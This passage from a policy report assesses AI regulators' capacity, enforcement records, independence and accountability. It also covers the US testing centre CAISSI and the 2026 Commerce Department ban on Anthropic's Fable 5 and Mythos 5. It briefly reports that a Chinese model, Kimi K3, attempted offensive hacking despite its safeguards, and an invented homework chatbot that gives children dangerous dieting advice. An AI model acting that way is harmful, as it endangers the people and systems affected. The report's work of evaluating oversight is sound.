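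The power to demand information is partly a matter of a regulator's mandate, but how the regulator uses it is a matter of capacity. One should check what happens to a company that refuses or gives a false answer, whether the power covers unreleased models, and how often the regulator has used it. If a company can refuse without penalty, the power is of little use. It is harder to interpret a regulator never having used the power, since companies may be answering informal questions because they know a formal demand could follow.

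A regulator must also be able to assess the information it receives. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) argues that a regulator can require companies to be transparent and still be unable to tell whether they are. One test is whether the regulator has ever sent a report back because the evidence did not support the conclusion.

The enforcement record should include how many investigations the regulator opened and finished, how long they took, how large the companies were, and whether the penalties survived appeal. Simple counts can mislead. By July 2026 Singapore had issued 146 correction orders under its law against online falsehoods, while the European Commission took almost two years to reach its first decision under the Digital Services Act, a €120 million fine on X. Ordering a correction to one post takes much less work than investigating a whole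 platform, so the numbers don't show that Singapore's office is more capable.

Few cases may also mean that nobody was looking for offenders. South Korean police made about 16 arrests from 793 reports of sexual deepfakes over roughly three years. In the first nine months of 2024, when they had a dedicated task force, they caught 387 suspects from 812 reports. A tougher law came only that September, so it can't explain most of the change. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* cautions that public attention rose at the same time, but the low number of earlier arrests clearly didn't mean there were few offenders.

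### Why few incidents prove little

A lack of AI scandals may not show that a government's oversight works. Niu (2026) argues in *The Chancellor Trap* that a capable administration can deal with failures internally, so they never become public. The title refers to the ministers of imperial China who controlled which documents reached the emperor.

Niu tested this idea on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. The outcome was whether the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue based on media reports and similar sources, had any entry for a country in a given year. The main explanatory variable was the country's score the year before on the United Nations' index of online government services. Niu compared each country with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between countries, such as the language of their press.

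Countries were less likely to have a recorded incident after their online services improved. In the main model, the estimate was −1.0 with a standard error of 0.5, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The estimate from a second model was significant, but it was based on only six countries because the other four had incidents either every year or never. In years with incidents, better online services had no clear relationship with the number of incidents per inhabitant.

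Niu acknowledges that the database records publicity, not failures, so the results can't rule out that capable states are simply safer. Niu also warns that ten countries are too few for precise conclusions and calls the exercise a "plausibility probe". The index also measures government services, not AI regulation, and it's unclear how better services, such as an improved tax website, would keep a private company's AI failure out of the newspapers.

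Niu adds two cases in which serious harm built up for a long time before it became a political issue. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, an automated system demanded money from welfare recipients and left them to prove they didn't owe it. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal also happened in a highly digital administration. Both cases are famous because the harm eventually came out, so they can't show how often such harm stays hidden.

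A regulator that prevents every failure and one that never hears of any will both have no incidents on record. One can tell them apart by checking whether the regulator actively looks for problems, for instance through unannounced inspections, compulsory incident reports or tests of randomly chosen products.

### A coverage calculation

Another test of capacity compares a regulator's output with the size of its job. In an invented example, a regulator has 20 evaluators who each work 44 weeks a year, which gives 880 person-weeks. A full test of one model takes 30 person-weeks, so the team can finish 29 tests a year. If developers release 40 models that the law covers each year, the regulator tests about 73 per cent of them and its backlog grows by 11 a year.

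| Invented case | Tests a year | Share of 40 releases | Yearly growth of backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 evaluators, 30 person-weeks per test | 29 | 73% | 11 |
| 20 evaluators, 60 person-weeks per test | 14 | 35% | 26 |
| 15 evaluators, 30 person-weeks per test | 22 | 55% | 18 |

If tests take twice as long, coverage falls by half, even with the same staff and budget. This could easily happen as models take on longer tasks, because evaluators must design those tasks and read the results. Testing every model would take 28 evaluators at the original pace and 55 at the slower one. The last row shows the effect of five vacancies.

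A regulator with enough evaluators on a yearly average may also have too few when launches coincide. If developers allow only two weeks of access before release, the 20 evaluators have 40 person-weeks in that time, enough for one full test and a third of another. They could not fully test two models launching in the same fortnight.

A high percentage can mislead if the regulator tests the easy models and leaves out the most capable one. The regulator could also halve the length of each test to cover all 40 releases, but AISI's results show that a short test with a small token budget may miss the abilities the regulator is looking for. The land claims in Colombia's backlog remained valid while their owners waited, but a model in the regulator's backlog is already in use and may be obsolete by the time the regulator tests it.

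### How US agencies handled their AI duties

Lawrence and colleagues carried out the most detailed check of whether a government did what its own AI rules required. They divided two executive orders, from 2019 and 2020, and the AI in Government Act of 2020 into 45 requirements. In October and November 2022, they searched public sources for evidence that agencies had met each one, giving the agencies the benefit of the doubt where the wording was vague.

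The study confirmed that agencies had met fewer than 40 per cent of the requirements, and only about 27 per cent on its detailed count. Agencies had clearly missed seven, and another 26 could not be judged from public evidence. The study therefore does not show how much agencies did without publishing it, but several of the requirements were themselves duties to publish.

One of these duties required agencies with regulatory powers to publish a plan listing their legal authority over AI and any rules they intended to make. Of the 41 agencies that the duty probably covered, 36 (about 88 per cent) had published no plan. The Department of Energy published a plan with "None" in every section, while the health department's plan listed 11 relevant statutes and four planned actions.

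Lawrence and colleagues blame unclear instructions as well as a lack of expertise, staff and committed leadership. The White House had not said which agencies had to produce a plan, and the researchers got no answer when they asked. Part of what looks like weak capacity therefore came from a badly written mandate.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 23 of them a year later. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that ten had met all the AI requirements specific to them. Twenty had submitted lists of their AI uses, but 15 of these lists were incomplete or inaccurate, and two included systems that turned out not to be AI. GAO made 35 recommendations. Agencies had carried out four of them by July 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

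Stanford HAI's follow-up found that by October 2024, 86 per cent of the agencies it examined had published a newer kind of AI plan or a statement that they did not use AI, compared with 12 per cent for the earlier plans. The figures are not quite comparable, because the 86 per cent covers only large agencies and a different document. But the 24 biggest agencies all complied within weeks of the deadline, so they could evidently do this kind of work when the White House pressed for it. President Trump revoked the executive order behind this push in January 2025, and new instructions replaced the old ones that April.

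### New bodies and paper bodies

A new regulator with a statute, a few staff and no finished cases looks much like a Paper Leviathan in the loose sense. Two or three years of records are usually enough to tell the two apart.

In a new regulator's first year, the main sign of capacity is hiring. A working regulator fills its technical posts and publishes its procedures, while a paper one often fills its legal and communications posts and leaves the technical ones open. By the second year, a working regulator should have made formal demands for information and opened investigations, including some into large companies. By the third, it should have finished some of those investigations. The Commission spent two years on the X case, which suggests that a major decision is unlikely much earlier.

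Missed deadlines also help distinguish a new body from a paper one. A new body may miss its first deadline, explain why and meet the next, while a paper body lets each deadline pass without comment. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that the US Small Business Administration published none of the required lists of its AI uses from 2021 through 2024 and released its first in March 2026. A slow start could explain missing one year but not four in a row.

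Another test is whether a regulator's leaders ask for the resources they lack. If a short-staffed regulator has never requested more engineers, its leaders may be content with its weakness, which was part of the problem in Colombia.

A regulator can get better at its work and still move closer to being a paper body if its workload grows faster. Suppose the regulator in the example finishes 10 per cent more tests each year while the number of releases rises by 25 per cent a year. After three years, its coverage will have fallen from 73 to about 49 per cent.

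### Private auditors and AI tools

If governments can't hire enough engineers, they could let private auditors do the testing. Brundage and colleagues favour this because it would avoid relying entirely on the government's expertise. Investors similarly rely on private accountants to check a company's books. Private firms can also pay more and hire faster.

Several American states are turning to independent auditors. In July 2026 Illinois became the first to require large AI developers to hire one every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor must have suitable experience and be given access to all the material it needs (DLA Piper, 2026). California followed in September with a framework for private verification bodies and a state register of AI auditors (CIO Dive). Most of the Illinois law takes effect in January 2027 and the audit duty comes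 later (Wilson Sonsini), so nobody can yet judge how well it works.

Brundage and colleagues themselves describe the main difficulties with private auditing. Probably only a few hundred specialists, including those in government, test frontier models for safety full time, so private auditors would compete with regulators for staff. Developers often pay the testers and decide whether to give them access next time, which gives testers a reason to soften critical reports. Brundage and colleagues want rules on auditors' independence and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a firm's accreditation.

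That body would need experts too, although checking a sample of audits takes fewer people than testing every model. Private audits add to a regulator's capacity only if the regulator can read the full reports, reject poor audits and act on the findings of good ones.

AI tools could also save staff time. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes assistants that would let overstretched congressional staff ask questions about an agency's records in ordinary language, and calls them an "attention multiplier". A regulator could use similar tools to read developers' safety reports or run tests. If these tools cut each test in the invented example from 30 person-weeks to 15, the same 20 evaluators could do 58 tests a year, enough to cover all 40 releases.

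The tools would not give the regulator access to a model that a developer withholds, or reduce the compute that a long test requires. They also can't make officials want to use their powers. Even according to the same proposal, AI can't compel legislators to oversee agencies if they would rather not. Niu also warns that approving a polished draft produced by software is much easier than checking the evidence, so officials may sign conclusions that they do not understand.

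A regulator can guard against this by using some of the time saved for checks. In the example, testing all 40 models with the tools would take 600 of the 880 person-weeks. The evaluators could use the other 280 to repeat nine tests without the tools and compare the results.

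## How to test whether a regulator is constrained

To classify a regulator as constrained, one should look for both a rule that lets outsiders challenge it and a case in which someone used that rule successfully, because a law can contain every check on a regulator without anyone using them. The eight checks are a statute that limits discretion, published standards, reasons for decisions, appeal to a court, legislative hearings and budget control, protection from arbitrary dismissal, publication of findings, and access for the press, researchers and civil society. A constrained regulator need not meet all eight, but outsiders need a way to learn about its decisions and a way to reverse them.

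### Statutes, standards and reasons

A judge can check a ban on an AI model against a statute that names the dangers, the evidence required and a deadline, but has almost nothing to check it against if the statute allows bans on any model "contrary to the public interest". One sign that such limits work is that the regulator has dropped a case because it had no power to pursue it. Broad wording is easier to defend in AI than in most fields because legislators can't foresee what next year's models will do. A regulator with a broad statute can still narrow its own discretion by publishing standards.

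A regulator should publish its standards before its first big decision and refer to them in its decisions. Developers then know what they have to show, and outsiders can check whether the regulator treats developers alike. The regulator may have to keep its exact test questions private, because a developer could train a model on the answers, but it should still disclose what it tests for and what counts as a failure.

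Reasons for decisions are harder to judge, because a regulator can explain itself at length without listening to anyone. US federal agencies generally have to publish a draft of a binding rule, invite comments and consider them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which a scholar named Love analyzed 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often discussed comments they went on to reject, and Love argues they did this to build a record they could defend in court.

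A record of comments and the agency's replies is useful because a judge needs something to review, and many comments deserve rejection. But the number of comments an agency answers is weak evidence that any of them influenced the rule. A draft that changed after criticism, with an explanation of why, is better evidence. Chinese authorities also publish draft AI rules for comment, so an invitation to comment does little by itself to show that a regulator is constrained.

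### Courts, hearings and budgets

*Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* (2016) examines competition authorities in 30 OECD countries. In all of them, parties affected by a decision could appeal to a court. The existence of a right of appeal therefore hardly distinguishes these regulators, and the details of that right matter more.

A test should check whether anyone besides the developer may sue, because developers don't challenge a regulator for being too lenient with them. It should also check how long courts take, since a ruling after three years is of little use if the model left the market after one. The best evidence that a regulator is constrained is a case it lost, followed by proof that it obeyed the ruling. A regulator that has won every case may be careful, or judges may defer to it.

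Legislatures can require a regulator to submit plans, budgets and annual reports, and can summon its head to a hearing. These duties are easy to find in a statute but can become routine. One should check whether the committee received the documents it asked for, whether it heard from anyone besides the regulator and the companies, and whether anything changed afterwards.

Maman, Jordana and colleagues, in *Assessing the Democratic Deficit of Regulatory Authorities*, compared rules with practice at 49 regulators of finance, food safety and data protection in Europe and Israel. Regulators in Belgium and Denmark and at the EU level scored above average on their legal accountability duties but below average on accountability in practice. The pattern was reversed in Poland, Germany and Israel. The comparison is tentative because only 23 regulators answered the questions about practice. A below-average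 score also doesn't necessarily mean that a regulator broke a rule.

A legislature's control over a regulator's budget is a powerful but imprecise check. Cutting the budget punishes the regulator, but it doesn't reverse the decision that angered the legislature, and it may stop useful work. Withholding part of the budget until the regulator hands over a particular report is more precise.

Some regulators are funded by fees from the companies they oversee, and researchers disagree about how this affects their independence. An earlier study by the political scientists Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop ranks fees as more independent than government grants, while the study of competition authorities ranks them the other way round. Fee funding frees a regulator from relying on the treasury, but it can also make the regulator depend on the industry, especially if companies can choose which regulator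 to pay.

### Protection from arbitrary dismissal

A regulator's leaders are less likely to follow a minister's private instructions if the minister can't easily dismiss them. The law can give them a fixed term and allow dismissal only for reasons such as illness or misconduct. *The Formal Independence of Regulators* (Gilardi, 2005) compares the legal independence of agencies across 17 countries and seven sectors. Its index covers these protections, whether a politician may overturn an agency's decisions, and who controls the agency's budget and staff.

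Hanretty and Koop's *Shall the law set them free?* (2012) tested whether such rules work by tracing the careers of 321 chief executives at 87 agencies in 17 Western European countries. It scored agencies' actual independence by combining two signs of political interference: how often an agency's head changed within six months of a change of government, and how short the heads' tenures were on average.

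The law made some difference to how independent agencies were in practice. An increase of one standard deviation in formal independence, a typical gap between agencies, went with an increase of about 0.2 in actual independence, which had a standard deviation of about 0.8. An increase of one standard deviation in the rule of law, roughly the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom, went with a rise more than twice as large. Agencies were also more independent in countries where politicians needed the consent of more parties or institutions to act. Before Hanretty and Koop adjusted for such differences between countries, formal and actual independence were almost uncorrelated (0.03).

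*The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti 2010) reports an earlier comparison of 16 regulators that used more detailed evidence about each agency. Formal independence explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in how independent regulators were from politicians in practice. The German financial regulator and the Swedish competition authority were more independent in practice than on paper, while the Swedish financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms agency were less so. Both studies suggest that a dismissal clause copied from a country with strong courts may have little effect in a country without them.

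Turnover is a crude measure, since a head may keep the job for years by being obedient. Hanretty and Koop looked at the 26 heads who had served 12 years or more and found little sign of this. They also found that governments seldom dismiss heads outright. Far more often, a head resigns or the government does not renew the appointment. The chairman of Portugal's competition authority lost his post in this way after quarrelling with ministers over his aggressive treatment of former state-owned utilities. One should therefore check how each head's term ended, as well as what the law says about dismissal. A long, non-renewable term removes the temptation to please a minister near its end.

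Regulators in the United States have now largely lost their legal protection against removal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection and competition law, and for decades a president could remove its commissioners only for cause, such as neglect of duty. President Trump removed one commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, without such cause. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for him by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, reasoning that officials who exercise executive power must answer to the president. The same day it upheld the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank.

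According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can probably now remove members of dozens of other commissions without cause too. Congress can still tell agencies what procedures to follow. It could also require a quorum, or a supermajority that includes at least one minority-party member, although either could slow an agency down or stop it from acting. The ruling makes it easier for a president to direct or end an FTC case, but it doesn't make the FTC despotic, because Congress keeps these powers.

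### Publication and outside access

Most other checks on a regulator depend on it publishing its findings, because nobody can contest a decision they haven't heard about. A regulator can satisfy a transparency law by putting its organisation chart and strategy online. A harder test is whether it has ever published something that embarrassed a major developer or itself. Maman and colleagues found no country whose regulators scored above average on legal transparency duties but below average in practice. However, they measured practice leniently, by what was on the regulators' websites.

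Journalists and researchers also need access to the records and tests behind the published findings. An assessor could request records, time the response and measure how much of it is blacked out. For AI, it matters whether independent researchers can repeat a test or at least see its design. Civil society groups need a way to file complaints that the regulator must answer, and preferably the right to go to court if it doesn't.

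### When independence and accountability pull apart

An agency is politically independent if it makes its daily decisions without threats or favours from politicians and without trying to please them. It is accountable if others can require it to inform them about its decisions and explain them. Among the competition authorities, legal independence and legal accountability to politicians were only weakly related, with a correlation of −0.16 that was not statistically significant. Four of them show the range, with higher numbers meaning more of each quality:

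| Competition authority | Formal independence | Formal accountability to politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 2013–2014 | 2.17 | 1.23 |
| Japan, 2004–2014 | 1.31 | −1.40 |
| Slovakia, 2006–2011 | −1.39 | 1.20 |
| Germany, 2004–2014 | −1.44 | −0.99 |

On paper, the German authority has little independence or accountability to politicians, but a trade journal that rates such agencies gave it five stars out of five in the most recent year. Across the whole sample, agencies with more formal independence got better ratings. Agencies with more accountability to politicians got worse ratings, although this result disappeared in some versions of the analysis. *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* offers two possible explanations for the worse ratings. Routine reports take up staff time, and an agency that must explain itself to politicians may start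 anticipating what they want, which lets politics influence its decisions. The study didn't cover accountability to the public, and it measured the quality of the agencies' work, not how well anyone could restrain them.

Critics of independent agencies have a serious argument, because voters can remove a president but have no vote on a commissioner. NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts rejecting the idea that such agencies are free of the president and answer only to the people. The Cato Institute's *The Unaccountability Trap in Government* adds that keeping policymaking bodies away from elections makes citizens politically passive.

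Elections can't reverse a regulator's decision about one model, though, because they take place every few years and decide hundreds of questions at once. A president who controls the regulator can also stop an investigation of an ally without voters ever hearing of it. More independence strengthens constraint, in the sense used here, if it prevents this kind of interference, but weakens constraint if it also stops courts and the public from checking the regulator. More accountability to politicians strengthens constraint when they question the regulator in public and weakens it when they can influence the regulator in private.

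### Two invented agencies

Two imaginary countries, Tarvia and Selland, each have an agency that approves AI products for schools. The head of Tarvia's Authority serves a single seven-year term, and no minister may dismiss her or overrule her decisions. Fees from developers pay for the Authority's work. It publishes a list of approved products but no test reports, and only developers may appeal.

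Selland's Office is part of the education ministry. The minister can dismiss the Office's head at any time, and parliament votes on its budget every year. The Office must publish each test report with its reasons within 30 days, and anyone affected by a decision may appeal.

Both agencies approve the same homework chatbot, which turns out to give some children dangerous dieting advice. In Tarvia, a parents' association asks for the test report. The Authority refuses, and the court rules that parents have no right to sue. In Selland, the association reads the report and notices that none of the testers posed as a child. A court suspends the approval, and the Office withdraws it after repeating the test.

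Tarvia would score far higher than Selland on an index of formal independence, but only Selland passes the test of constraint. If both regulators have the capacity for their work, Selland's Office is a Shackled Leviathan and Tarvia's Authority is a Despotic Leviathan, however well the Authority's head behaves.

Suppose Selland's minister phones the head of the Office and asks him to delay an inspection of a company that employs many of the minister's voters. The head agrees because he wants to keep his job. The delay produces no published decision, so there is nothing to appeal. If such calls became routine, the Office would no longer count as constrained in its inspections, even though its approvals could still be challenged. Selland could prevent this by giving the head a fixed term. Tarvia could open its files and courts to parents without giving its minister any new power.

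### Regulatory capture

Benoît, a political scientist at Sciences Po, reviews the evidence for three outcomes that can follow when politicians hand power to an agency: interest groups gain control of it, it stays independent of both them and the politicians, or the politicians take control back. None of these amounts to constraint in Acemoglu and Robinson's sense, because in their account society holds the shackles. If an agency drops an investigation whenever a large developer objects, the public has no more control over it than before, even though the agency may look restrained.

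*Law Proofing the Future* names three features of AI that make capture likely: rapid innovation, companies that know more than their regulators, and the concentration of resources in a few firms. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture need not involve bribes. Officials who hear about a problem mostly from companies may come to see it as the companies do. The same work observes that AI threatens the interests of many established groups, including lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry. A regulator that kept a safe medical chatbot off the market to protect doctors' incomes would also be captured, though not by an AI company.

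Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed the themes of a US Senate subcommittee's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI. The participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and they used accounts of AI's past and future to argue for particular kinds of regulation. This shows who had access to the legislators, but not whether the industry got what it wanted. That access matters for the earlier checks because a committee that hears mostly from companies is a poor judge of whether a regulator is too lenient.

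Tran and colleagues looked for capture in written comments to US agencies. They collected 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten agencies, and used language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, whereas one would expect them to cite the most if they were overwhelming officials with technical material. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. All groups cited their own work, but a small cluster of organisations accounted for more than half of these self-citations.

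Tran and colleagues conclude there is little support for the idea that public comments alone give industry control through information. But the most useful information may reach officials in private meetings, and a developer describing how its own model works may have nothing to cite. The study also counted what commenters supplied without measuring what persuaded the agencies. Earlier research on federal rules in general, which Tran and colleagues review, found that businesses have disproportionate influence on the final text.

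A rule that companies like does not prove capture, because it may also be a good rule. Gilardi and Maggetti suggest looking at how often staff move between the agency and the industry, how often the two are in contact, and whether the agency's leaders hold other professional positions. For an AI regulator, one could also check whether it has ever decided against the largest developer on an important matter, and whether it treats small firms more harshly for the same conduct. In *Regulation after delegation*, a study of four European countries, Thatcher found that senior regulators and business people had fairly separate careers and that, in some countries, regulators and companies often fought in court. Capture is therefore not inevitable when an agency deals with powerful firms every day.

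A regulator also needs contact with industry. Few people outside the leading companies have trained a frontier model, and a regulator that refused to hire or consult those who had would make serious mistakes. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former US Environmental Protection Agency officials in which respondents valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. An agency can take such advice without being captured if it can check the advice against another source and is free to reject it. It should also disclose its meetings with companies and keep engineers away from cases that involve a recent employer.

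### Secrecy and its substitutes

Some test results should stay secret, at least for a while. A detailed record of how a model helped testers plan a biological attack, or a description of a weakness the developer hasn't fixed, could help a real attacker. National security is a much weaker reason for hiding which companies a regulator tests, what legal powers it uses, or whether it asked for a release to be delayed. The US government's unpublished framework for testing frontier models raises this problem. Someone outside the regulator should be able to review what it classifies, because a regulator that alone decides what is secret can hide its own mistakes.

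When the public can't see the evidence, a few people with security clearance can review it on the public's behalf. In Britain, members of Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee read classified material and publish reports with the sensitive passages removed. A similar committee could examine tests of AI models. It would need technical staff with clearance, since a legislator who reads a 200-page evaluation alone may miss what the testers left out. Its members couldn't tell their colleagues what they had read, but they could hold up the agency's budget or demand a change in the law.

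Inspectors general are watchdogs inside US government agencies who can read internal files and who report to both Congress and the agency's head. They are well placed to discover that an agency softened a finding or skipped a test, but they can't overturn its decisions. They also need protection from dismissal as much as regulators do. President Trump removed more than a dozen of them in one evening in January 2025.

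Delayed publication works best for temporary dangers. An agency could publish a summary immediately and the full report 90 days after the developer fixes the weakness it describes, unless a judge agrees to a longer delay. If a report explains how to make a pathogen, that information remains dangerous for much longer, so the agency might never publish those passages. A long delay also weakens publication as a check on the agency, because the public can still learn from a bad decision but can no longer reverse it.

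A secret regulator can still be constrained if at least one outsider can read the whole file and at least one can reverse the decision. A court sitting in closed session can do both. Norvia's Signals Office, a fictional regulator that can order any AI model off the market under a secret decree, fails this test because no court may hear complaints against it. It could pass and still keep its methods secret if developers and the people who rely on their models could take their cases to judges with security clearance, and if the Office obeyed the rulings. The judges should publish how many cases they hear and how often they rule against the Office, so that the public has some way to tell whether they are doing their job.

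## United States federal oversight

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) tests frontier models for the US government but cannot make developers do anything. The Commerce Department's export-control office does little testing, but in June 2026 it made a developer withdraw two models within hours. CAISSI doesn't fit any of the four types. Control over the release of frontier models is best classed as despotic, although the strict paper type is also defensible. This result is surprising because Acemoglu and Robinson use the United States as a standard example of a shackled state.

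### CAISSI's mandate and means

CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency within the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It has been called CAISSI since the second half of 2026.

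The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* sets out the tasks of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified tests for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, and compares American models with foreign ones. It also has to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments, which is an unusual task for a body that tests AI safety.

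The answer to the question about mandate is no. None of these tasks comes with a power to demand a model, delay a release or impose a fine, and the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* confirms that the centre has no authority to restrict models. The centre also has no statute of its own, although a House committee approved a bill in June 2026 that would give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

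CAISI's capacity is harder to judge. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. At an assumed $250,000 a year per specialist, including overheads, the entire budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for compute. The story calls the centre "tiny" and says staff have left.

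Its leaders have left too. In April 2026 the centre hired Collin Burns, an AI researcher who used to work at Anthropic, and the administration removed him four days later. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to Lutnick that many people blamed the removal on the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Since then Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, has also run the centre, which still had no permanent director in November. Hanretty and Koop counted short tenures as a sign of political interference.

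The centre has nevertheless kept working. NIST lists 2026 evaluations of several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and two versions of GLM. It also lists a joint assessment with Britain's AISI, which found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. The centre has also drafted guidance on measuring how much AI helps people with tasks they could not do alone, and is taking comments until February 2027.

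These evaluations show that CAISI can test a model competently. They reveal less about its access to American models, because anyone can download the weights of the Chinese models it tested. A team this small could test a few important models a year but would struggle to keep up with every frontier release.

### Publication and reporting to the White House

In early June 2026, administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies carried out a new executive order on AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to unnamed sources cited by the Wall Street Journal.

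The pause was partial. The centre must have published its evaluation of GLM-5.2 after the instruction, because that model came out on 16 June. But every model evaluation on NIST's list since then is of a Chinese model. Khanna complained in August that, according to press reports, even the latest of these left out results on propaganda and censorship. Under the administration's own AI plan, the centre was supposed to publish such results where appropriate.

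The public can read about weaknesses in Chinese models but not about what the government has recently found in American ones. Security may justify withholding some of those findings, but not the terms on which companies let the government test their models. Khanna asked Lutnick about reports that the centre had removed documents describing these testing agreements.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected too. In a letter of 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he asked the administration to let the centre publish its research as far as possible. He addressed it to Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, rather than to the centre's head. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) helps explain why, relaying a report by The Information, a news site, that Lutnick had invited the two men to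 co-manage the centre about six months before October.

According to the same report, three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official explained that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An informal arrangement is harder to check than a formal one because no published document specifies who may see or change a draft report.

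Some people quoted by ABC News welcome the change, since closeness to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. Those could well improve its capacity, but the closeness would also make it easier for officials to suppress a finding that embarrassed a favoured company. In August the Commerce Department removed from its scientific integrity policy commitments against suppressing, delaying or altering data, according to a letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The policy covers the department's agencies, and a letter from the Office of Senator Wyden (2026) names NIST among those whose data the public relies on. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a CAISI finding. If someone did, staff would have fewer commitments to appeal to than they had in July.

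CAISI has some means but no powers, so it belongs in the table's unnamed row, for capable bodies that cannot compel anyone. It is easily mistaken for a paper body.

If White House officials began using CAISI's results to decide which models to hold back, CAISI's engineers would count towards the White House's capacity. Developers might also become less willing to cooperate, as the Atlantic Council warns, because anything they told the testers could lead to a ban.

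### From a voluntary order to a ban

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. It gave access only to selected companies and agencies so they could repair their systems. The announcement alarmed the government, which had promised throughout the previous year not to burden AI companies.

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The director of the NSA would decide which models were powerful enough to be covered, using a classified test of their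 hacking abilities. CAISI does not appear in the order, and NIST has only a consultative role.

The order also states that nothing in this part authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Industry had opposed even the voluntary version. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), an earlier draft gave the government 90 days, and Trump rejected it because he feared it would stifle innovation.

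Ten days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was on general sale. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and only a limited group could use it.

The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply and could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

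The government eased its controls in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of large American companies and government agencies, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. He explained that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these "trusted partners" (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

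Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government. According to Lutnick's letter lifting the controls, Anthropic had agreed to actively look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Anthropic and the government negotiated these terms in private, so other developers could not use them to learn what the government would expect.

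### What export-control law covers

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and detailed regulations. A company needs a licence only if the regulations cover the item, the company is exporting it, and BIS requires a licence for that kind of export. Exporting without a required licence can lead to civil and criminal penalties.

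The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop or use a controlled item. They exempt widely available software. An export usually means sending something abroad, but someone in the United States who releases technology or source code to a foreigner also makes a "deemed export", which the law treats as a shipment to the foreigner's home country.

BIS normally imposes a licence requirement by putting an item on a public list or restricting certain uses and users. It can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes the requirement immediately, confidentially and without public consultation. BIS had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The letter to Anthropic was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends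 Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the law the letter cites. One provision concerns military-intelligence uses by people from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. The letter didn't mention any such use, but the ban applied to foreigners of every nationality except lawful US residents. Commerce also relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

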